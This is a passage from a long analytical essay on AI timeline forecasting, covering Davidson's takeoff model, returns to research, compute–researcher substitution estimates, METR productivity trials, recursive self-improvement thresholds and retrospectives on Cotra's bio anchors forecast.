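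They were less impressed by methods for selecting better data. In one experiment they cite, removing poor text helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and in another, careful selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. Patel and Han's later finding that most pretraining progress came from better data suggests they were too pessimistic. The large upward revision of 2024 also depended partly on filtering, and volume is hard to separate from quality when the estimate of usable data depends on how well developers can filter.

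The market for expert-written data also supports the objection. Suppose a company spends $100 million on experts who each charge $100 an hour and write 1,000 words an hour. It gets a billion words, about 0.0004% of the usable stock. That is too little to justify the purchase for volume alone, but it can be worth the money if the experts write down things that the web doesn't contain, or design tasks and tests that a model can practise on thousands of times. Surge AI's billion-dollar revenue suggests that developers already think so.

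The two studies established how much public text exists to within about an order of magnitude, but not when a shortage would slow AI down. The timing matters much less now because developers found other things to train on. For a timeline model, the 2024 estimate is now most useful as a limit on pretraining with human text alone.

Neither study estimated the supply of training environments, which Cotra also said her model left out. Environments are fairly easy to build for short tasks with clear answers, but for a month-long project, somebody has to define success, build a realistic setting and wait for each attempt to finish. A long effective horizon poses much the same difficulty, so a developer with enough text but too few suitable environments may still face the problem Cotra ranked second.

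## How strongly AI speeds up AI research

In the models described so far, people do all the research. But an AI system can write code and analyse experiments long before it can transform the economy, so weaker systems may help developers reach the training requirement sooner.

Tom Davidson added this feedback in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long "takeoff" would last, meaning the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of that, so automating 20% of their tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

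### A distance and a speed

Davidson's distance is the effective FLOP gap, the factor of effective compute between those two kinds of AI. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible, because the evidence is weak and points in different directions. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five orders. Human brains suggest a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, and by an extrapolation he calls heroic, a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, which seems enough. A network ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation to train, so this argument gives two orders. The gap also depends on horizon length, which Cotra was uncertain about. If short training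 examples are enough for 20% of tasks while the rest require month-long ones, the gap is more than five orders.

Davidson measured speed by the growth of effective compute, which depends on algorithms, the price of computation and spending, as in Cotra's model. With rising investment but no help from AI, he expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gave a takeoff of twelve years, which fell to five when he let AI take over research tasks as it improved.

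Suppose AI takes over a share x of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work. If AI increases the work done on its own tasks by the same factor, total research also rises by that factor. AI may do far more than that, but the tasks that still need people limit how much this helps. Under Davidson's guess for the strength of that limit, research can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of the tasks would therefore make research 2 to 8 times as productive, and automating three quarters would make it 4 to 64 times as productive.

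Davidson also gives a simpler calculation that explains most of the effect. Let u be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose research without AI reduces u at a constant speed of 1. Reducing u from 0.8 to 0 then takes 0.8 units of time. If research instead runs at the lower of the two speeds above, 1/u, the same reduction takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units. Takeoff is therefore 2.5 times as fast, which is close to the simulation's result.

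Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, but his median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than hers for transformative AI. He attributes about six years of such shifts to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending. If the training requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider gap between it and the requirement for useful AI makes takeoff slower but brings full automation closer, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up the research.

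### The inputs that mattered most

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. His version of Cotra's training requirements had a median of about 1e36 FLOP. When he replaced them with a distribution centred on 1e31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

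He also moved each input from its conservative value to its aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The table ranks the most important inputs.

| Rank | Input | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | Effective compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | How much less is enough for 20% of tasks |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | How much progress speeds up at once when research effort doubles |
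| 4 | Returns to software research | How quickly better algorithms become harder to find |
| 5 | Ease of automating research | Whether AI takes over research tasks before other work |
| 6 | Bottlenecks | How far the tasks AI can't do hold back research |
| 7 | Thinking time | How far a model can make up for less training by thinking longer |

This ranking is for the length of takeoff, so a ranking for the date could differ. Davidson thought the gap was probably the most important and uncertain input after the training requirement. He also called for further work on a related puzzle. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts, which should make people suspicious of any model in which AI passes through the human range on most valuable work in less than ten years.

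Nobody seems to have measured the gap. That would require good estimates of the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, for models trained with different amounts of compute. Researchers have made more progress on the inputs that describe research, though often this has meant finding out how little they can learn from the data.

### Returns to research

Epoch AI was well placed to know Davidson's ranking, since it wrote the code for his model and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The following year, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed the ways to estimate returns to research in *Estimating Idea Production*. They say they were especially interested in software because they wanted parameter values for it "for reasons independent of this work", which they don't name. Davidson's model is an obvious candidate, since two of the three had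 given him feedback on it, but this evidence is circumstantial.

Their starting point is an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the technology, I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. λ is Davidson's parallelisation penalty. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The returns to research are r = λ/β. When effort grows steadily for long enough, each doubling of effort produces r doublings of efficiency.

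Now suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let developers run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. With λ = 1 and r = 1.25, if the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months, the second takes about ten and a half and the third about nine. This pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, so some limit has to stop it. With r = 0.5 instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing. Davidson estimated r for software at about 1.25, just above the threshold for acceleration. He put the probability of a temporary acceleration of this kind at roughly 65%.

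Erdil and colleagues first tried their methods on the whole US economy, where the data are unusually good. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives r = 0.27. A more careful fit gave 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06 if they excluded solutions in which more research slows progress.

But they couldn't estimate β and λ separately, because productivity and research effort both climbed steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. This reduces the useful sample from 67 years to 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about three. They couldn't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as economists had measured it, made no difference to productivity. The separate values matter because r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on λ − β.

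A worse problem for software is that nobody knows what to count as effort, as Grace had already found in 2013. Efficiency is fairly easy to measure for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that volunteers have improved continually since 2013, but the effort behind it could include only the few people who work on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrow group usually grows faster in a young field because it starts so small, and faster growth in effort means a lower r for the same improvement. Counting people leaves out the computers they use for experiments. The narrow count also misses ideas from outside the group, such as the neural network that made Stockfish's efficiency jump when its developers added it in 2020.

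*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) later summarized Erdil and colleagues as finding that returns above 1 are possible, though the evidence was imperfect and varied by area. The estimate could therefore still be above or below 1, the threshold that matters.

### Whether researchers can replace computation

The condition r > 1 also assumes that AI researchers can make progress without more chips for their experiments. If every good idea needs a large training run to test it, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Davidson included this limit in his model but had little evidence about how strong it is.

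Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of researchers rises by 1% relative to the price of computation, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computation per researcher. Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the computation available for research, L is the number of researchers, and γ sets the weight on computation. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows the results if computation stays fixed and γ is one half.

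| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold | 1.41-fold | 1.46-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited researchers can't do more than double research effort. Research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, and progress can then accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then already have produced an explosion. For σ above 1, they get the same condition as before, r > 1.

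They estimated σ from four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, one per company per year. If w is the wage and p is the price of computation, the formula implies that

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

so σ is the slope of a straight line. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes researchers and computation good substitutes.

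Their other specification counts experiments instead of FLOP. Results from a 2016-sized model may not apply to a 2024 model, so researchers may need experiments near the size of the largest current models. Whitfill and Wu estimate the number of these experiments by dividing research computation by training computation. Training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to computation. This version gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

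| Data used | σ, counting FLOP | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the pattern as qualitatively the same in every check. This slightly overstates the consistency, because one value, 0.89, is below 1 rather than above it.

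The estimate near zero deserves less weight than its small standard error suggests. No company publishes a long record of its research computation, so Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes a constant number of frontier experiments. It also puts training computation on both sides of their equation, where it cancels out, so the estimate depends on whether companies hired fewer people when researchers became relatively expensive. They didn't, but fast-growing companies might have kept hiring at almost any value of σ.

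The ratio may also be badly wrong. It assumes that experiments and other work outside final training runs use a third as much computation as the final runs. Epoch AI has estimated that such work took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, which is nine times the share for final runs. A constant error wouldn't affect either slope, but both could change if the true ratio drifted over the decade.

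Which answer is closer to the truth depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, and whether they keep getting better at it. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements only help at large scale, which is evidence for the pessimistic answer. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. For Davidson's purposes, their study replaced a guess with two estimates that have opposite implications.

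People could be the bottleneck instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complementary, so the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. Better technology lets developers run more AI researchers on the same chips and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments, so it doesn't help decide between the answers Whitfill and Wu give.

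### Trials with programmers

A simpler approach is to measure directly how much faster people work with AI. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers of major open-source software projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each expected to take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Domenic, a participant who worked on the jsdom project, gives a 95% interval of 2 to 40% longer.

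The result surprised many people, but the setting was unusual. The developers knew their own projects extremely well, and the AI tools were from early 2025. The result was good evidence against assuming that AI must speed up expert programmers, but weak evidence about later tools.

METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (about 1.2 times as fast), with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time (about 1.04 times as fast), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, AI now sped up the returning developers instead of slowing them down, but their interval was wider than in the first trial.

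METR is cautious about the new figures because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to join or kept some tasks out of the trial. Dubach reports that the sample included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and that 30 to 50% of developers withheld some tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

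A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. If she keeps those four out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk having to do them by hand, the trial measures a saving of 5% instead of the true 35%. A developer who supervises several AI agents at once may also complete many more tasks in a day without finishing any single task sooner, and METR's trial would miss this gain because it timed single tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

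People's own estimates are much higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of them. Technical workers in a May 2026 METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR found self-reports quite unreliable in its first trial, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, so the upward trend is more credible than any of the individual figures.

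The input to Davidson's model is AI's effect on research as a whole, which includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results, so even a perfect measurement of programming speed wouldn't provide it. METR lists its trials under the assessment of AI research acceleration, so it was clearly interested in the same question, but no evidence links the trials to Davidson's ranking in particular.

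### Whether the loop sustains itself

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, put these pieces together in September 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input stopped growing. Their condition is a product of three terms:

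return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both grew about threefold a year, so the return is 1. They take the last term from the relationship between training compute and index scores, in which multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

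They had almost no evidence for that middle term, so they made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, each point raises their productivity by about 9%.

At that rate, each pass through the loop improves algorithms less than the one before. If a discovery makes algorithms 2.7 times as efficient, capability rises by 6.5 points, research effort rises about 1.8-fold, and the extra effort eventually improves algorithms by another 1.8-fold. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

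The comparison between 9% and 15% is sensitive to the assumed annual gain from algorithms. They used a threefold gain, but they also list Ho's estimate of tenfold, which covers all of training, and an estimate of 2.5-fold for the largest training runs, which they attribute to Gundlach and colleagues. The table shows the threshold recalculated with other values, keeping their 6.5.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of research effort | Effort needed per point |
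|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs) | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho) | 3-fold | 7% |
| 10-fold (Ho) | 5-fold | 11% |

Using Ho's figure alone lowers the threshold below 9% and reverses the conclusion. The original conclusion holds again if research effort has also been growing faster. That may well have happened recently, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

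The estimate of 9% per point is at least as doubtful. It is probably too high as an average, because Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their gain and engineers' work is only part of research. If their labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling it raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But an average since early 2025 could also understate the gain from the latest point of capability, since the newest models may contribute much more than those of a year earlier. The overall judgement is reasonable, but the distance to the threshold remains uncertain.

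Observing the speed of progress won't show whether the threshold has been crossed either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same kind of threshold using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Improvements amplify themselves when the number is above 1. This can begin before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be very fast when the number is below 1, for example because investment is growing rapidly.

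Passing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee transformative AI. AI systems might become very good at problems whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making training code run faster, but remain mediocre at work that is slow or difficult to judge. Some of those gains are limited because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt, which ends when the parts of the process that AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

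### Data that companies could provide

Forecasters' expectations also vary. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

Only a few companies train leading models, and most are young, so Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. More years of data would add limited information because staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially at these companies, and each new year mostly repeats the last, as with American productivity. The relationship is also changing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, and if that is right, a decade of records contains no information about how much AI helps.

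Companies already hold some of the missing numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish how much computation they have used to train their models since 2024, and how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. There are no public data on the last of these. Cunningham and his co-authors think companies could share such figures without revealing much, but that is for the companies to judge, and the figures would interest rivals.

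To measure substitution properly, a company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computation and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu hope to run such trials. Because they would be expensive, the 2026 paper suggests two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

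The survey would be easy to run, but it would be hard to estimate σ from the answers. In the table of researchers and computation above, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and no manager can predict progress precisely enough to tell those apart. The gap is wider with ten times as many researchers, at 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold. Few companies could hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but they could run ten times as many AI agents on a fixed budget of experimental computation. That would also be much closer to the situation Davidson was trying to model.

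A similar design could replace METR's trials. A company could randomly give research teams either its newest model or the previous one, instead of asking people to work without AI, which many now refuse to do. The difference in the teams' progress, divided by the difference in the models' index scores, would be a direct estimate of the effort gained per point. If the models were one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain, so it would need many teams or models much further apart.

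## Whether the forecast dates became less uncertain

One way to test how the research affected the forecasts is to put newer inputs into the old models and compare the dates. Marius Hobbhahn did this for Cotra's bio anchors model in 2022, and tried to change as few inputs as possible. His best guess was that the computation needed for a fixed result halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years. He also estimated that the price of computation halves every 2.8 years, slightly slower than in her version. He assumed a transformative model about thirty times smaller than hers, and cut the combined weight on the genome and evolution anchors from 20% to 4%.

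| | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Years from 10th to 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2032 | 2052 | 2085 | 53 |
| Hobbhahn's best guess for the model | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 | 27 |
| Hobbhahn's own view in 2022 | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 | 30 |

His own date is later than the one from his version of the model because he allowed for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out. All the dates are approximate. The first two rows show when somebody could afford the training run, and he thought it might take up to four more years for such a system to be built and affect the economy.

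The range halved in calendar years, but the wait more than halved, from 32 years after 2020 to 14 years after 2022. Cotra's 75th percentile was about five times as far away as her 10th, while Hobbhahn's was ten times as far away as his 10th (or 7.5 times, if his 10th percentile was really 2026). Relative to the length of the wait, his forecast was therefore less certain than the one from Cotra's model. His range is narrower in years mainly because its dates are closer, which happens whenever a forecaster divides the same gap by a faster growth rate.

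His range also leaves out uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve, because he kept the halving times fixed, the practice he had criticised in Cotra's report. Much of the 16-year shift came from judgement. In the neural network anchors, a model thirty times smaller needs about 500 times less training computation, which saves almost seven years at Cotra's rates after 2025.

By December 2023, Hobbhahn's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) was 2030 or earlier. That is close to the 10th percentile of the forecast he had made a year earlier for transformative AI. He attributed the change to more conversations and thinking, and said he was confused about how quickly economic effects would follow.

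### Davidson's model with newer inputs

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) does the same for Davidson's model. The interactive version of that model originally gave 2040 for full automation of the economy, slightly earlier than the 2043 median from Davidson's simulations. Crox made two changes and reported the effect of each separately.

| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
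| Epoch AI's figures for growth in computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| A new estimate of what AI could already automate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The first change uses measured inputs, and the second starts from what AI systems could do in late 2024. Crox judged that the best of them, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and represented about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Starting from Crox's estimates, full automation would need about 2e32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less than the 1e36 Davidson had used.

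Crox admits that his estimate that AI could automate 2.5% of the tasks is hard to support with evidence. He relied partly on a METR test in which systems from that period did about as well at research engineering as people working for four hours. His forecast date isn't very sensitive to this guess, though. If AI could automate only 1% of the tasks, the requirement would be 5e32 FLOP, and at his growth rate developers would reach it only four or five months later.

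The six orders of magnitude matter much more. Crox's conservative scenario, which combines 1% automation with a gap of eight orders of magnitude, requires 1e35 FLOP. His central requirement is much lower than Davidson's, but it is not much more certain because nobody has measured this gap.

The two changes overlap, because a faster growth rate saves less time when less growth is needed. Epoch AI's growth figures bring the date forward by five or six years if Crox applies them first, and by three or four if he applies them second. The new estimate of present automation brings it forward by about eight years if applied first, and by about six if applied second. Crox credits the growth figures with roughly half of the total change, but judging by his own dates, their share seems to have been somewhat smaller.

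Crox also sketched an aggressive scenario with full automation by the end of 2026 and a conservative one with full automation around 2035. He calls both highly speculative, and they aren't percentiles. The nine years between them is a narrow range by the standards of these models, but the conservative date is at least five times as far from early 2025 as the aggressive one. Relative to the time remaining, the range is therefore no narrower than Cotra's.

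### Two accounts of the same growth

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Crox's work but gives different growth figures. Crox says effective compute grows about 12-fold a year and that Davidson's model assumed 2.5-fold. Alexander gives 10.7-fold, compared with 3.6-fold for Cotra and Davidson.

Both of the higher figures are the product of threefold yearly progress in algorithms and yearly growth in physical computation. They differ only in the second factor. Crox uses fourfold growth, the low end of Epoch AI's range of four to five. Alexander uses 3.6-fold growth, which he gets by combining separate trends in spending, prices and the length of training runs.

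The lower figures probably differ because they describe different periods. Cotra expected spending on the largest run to rise very steeply until 2025 and then double every two years. If spending had risen from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, her assumptions about prices and algorithms would give growth of about 3.8-fold a year, close to Alexander's figure. After 2025, her assumptions give 2.5-fold growth a year. The default settings of Davidson's interactive model also give about 2.5-fold, with physical computation less than doubling each year.

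Crox describes the result as AI scaling five times faster than the model had estimated, which makes the effect on the dates sound larger than it is. The dates depend on the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, which rises from 0.40 to 1.08 (2.7 times) with Crox's figures and from 0.56 to 1.03 (1.9 times) with Alexander's.

How much of the error came from algorithms also depends on whose figures are used. Alexander thinks algorithms caused most of it, because Cotra expected them to improve by 30% a year and the real figure was about 200%. Measured in orders of magnitude, better algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between his two growth rates. With Crox's figures, they account for a little over half, and growth in physical computation accounts for nearly all the rest.

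Neither comparison includes Cotra's almost tenfold correction to the starting price of computation, which is worth almost two years at 3.6-fold growth.

### Why the ranking missed the largest error

In 2021 Cotra told Filan that people should be most careful about the brain's computation, followed by effective horizon length. According to Alexander, most of the forecast's error instead came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. He quotes the report's warning that, of the model's four main components, this was the one Cotra had "spent the least time thinking about".

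He notes that another blogger, nostalgebraist, had come close to spotting the problem. Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that the report depended on computers continuing to get cheaper, and he mentioned only briefly that a separate forecast for algorithms was another reason for caution. He had identified the right input, but he didn't say that progress would be faster than Cotra thought.

Cotra entered the halving time for each anchor as a single number, so the model couldn't have shown how much that input mattered. Its probability curve reflected 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the training requirement but none about how fast algorithms would reduce it. Alexander suggests that if she had used a distribution, a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified the halving time as crucial.

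This is only partly convincing. Cotra's sources suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. If she had used that whole range and left everything else in Alexander's 3.6-fold growth rate unchanged, crossing twelve orders of magnitude would take 17 years at the fast end and 22 at the slow end, a difference of five years. The seven orders of magnitude between her short and long horizons make a difference of about 13 years, so horizon length would still have had a much larger effect.

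Threefold progress a year also means a halving time of seven or eight months, which is shorter than any in her sources' range. A distribution that fairly reflected the evidence available in 2020 would have given the later estimate little probability. Estimating the input better required new data, which a sensitivity analysis can't supply.

Cotra's ranking could therefore have been reasonable even though the largest known error was in an input other than the training requirement. An input with a narrow range can turn out to be further off than one with a very wide range. Forecasters can check her growth rates against five years of records, but they can't tell how wrong her training requirement was until a transformative model exists.

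Cotra also set a limit on how far algorithms could ever reduce the training requirement, but this second fixed value has attracted much less attention. The limit was two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon anchor, three for the medium-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. If algorithmic progress cut the requirement threefold each year, developers would reach the short-horizon limit in just over four years.

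A rough calculation of the limit's effect uses her medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP and her original trends for spending and prices, and assumes that the limit stops progress abruptly.

| Algorithmic progress | Year developers can afford the run |
|---|---|
| Halving every two years, limit of three orders of magnitude | 2043 |
| Threefold a year, same limit | 2043 |
| Threefold a year, no limit | 2032 |

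Correcting the rate alone makes no difference here, because algorithms reach the limit before 2043 either way. The correction moves the short-horizon median forward by only a year or two. Alexander writes that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to today's, but in Cotra's model that is true only if one also removes the limits. The limits were little more than guesses, and they now look too low. Cotra allowed the short-horizon anchor a hundredfold reduction in the computation needed over the rest of the century, but six years of threefold annual progress would already have reduced it about 700-fold.

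Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox's results don't support this. Crox gets late 2034 with those numbers alone, and 2030 or earlier only when he adds his estimate of what AI can already do. The assumption of slow algorithmic progress is still a large part of the explanation, but a forecaster who had known the right growth rates in 2020 would probably have predicted a date several years later than the 2026 forecasters Alexander has in mind.

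### Objections to the retrospective

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have determined Cotra's forecast date before she chose her inputs. If she had assumed faster algorithms, he argued, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. He accused her only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceiving anyone. As evidence, he pointed out that in 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her was moving. She had said the change came mostly from thinking and talking to people rather than from events in the world.

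Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom in choosing the rate, because she had found only one study that measured what she needed. She said openly that she had rounded its result down, and even rounding it up would have left her date far too late. The arithmetic supports him, since using the study's 16-month halving time unrounded would shorten the wait for twelve orders of magnitude from about 22 years to 18.

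The commenter answered that her 2022 update lists about five changes that shorten her timelines, and none of them is simply a faster rate for algorithms. So she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. This is a good reply, because the weights on the anchors were always judgements and gave her far more freedom than the rate did. But it shows only that social pressure could have affected the result, and the commenter conceded that his theory is worryingly hard to falsify.

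Other people got different answers from the same spreadsheet. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recalls replacing Cotra's inputs with ones he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition comes first, if the method can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo replied that, as he remembers it, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said his own intuitions still play a central role. The model was useful because he had to state which inputs he disagreed with, but it did little to make people with different intuitions agree.

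Yudkowsky objected more fundamentally, because he thought no choice of inputs could rescue the method. He expected researchers to find ways of using computation that the report hadn't considered. Alexander judged in his retrospective that no such shift had occurred, but Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it had. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, and he said this was exactly the kind of change he had meant, which didn't have to replace deep learning. He had written in his original essay that even a modest change would upset the calculation if it reduced the cost faster than by half every two years. Alexander edited that section of his post in response.

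By that standard, ordinary algorithmic progress was already enough. Threefold a year is much faster than halving every two years, and the threefold estimate comes largely from models that didn't use the new kind of reasoning. Alexander's and Yudkowsky's explanations therefore overlap more than it seems from their argument. Alexander and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether the anchors are useful for estimating the training requirement, and the evidence so far can't settle that.

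Karnofsky offered a different defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method was useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. On this reading, the errors did little harm, because if even slow progress would probably be enough by the 2050s, faster progress makes that limit later than necessary but not wrong. But Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know about the next fifteen years, and a late limit gives very little information about those. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a year close to the dates that many forecasters now treat as central.

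### How much forecasters disagree now

Forecasters in 2026 are predicting several different events, so their dates need some care.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
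| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, between 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered each question. The weaker Metaculus standard requires one system to pass several tests, including a Turing test and playing an old video game. The stronger standard adds harder tests, such as directing a robot to assemble a model car. Changing the definition alone moves the Metaculus date by four years.

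The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It uses a much more demanding standard, under which AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median of 2050 in the table is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. This implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an unconditional median some years later.

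That is slightly below the 47% that Cotra's model gave in 2020 for transformative AI by 2050. The definitions differ, but a forecast that Alexander calls no longer plausible is close to the middle of the forecasts from a current panel of experts. His description of the discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s leaves out much informed opinion.

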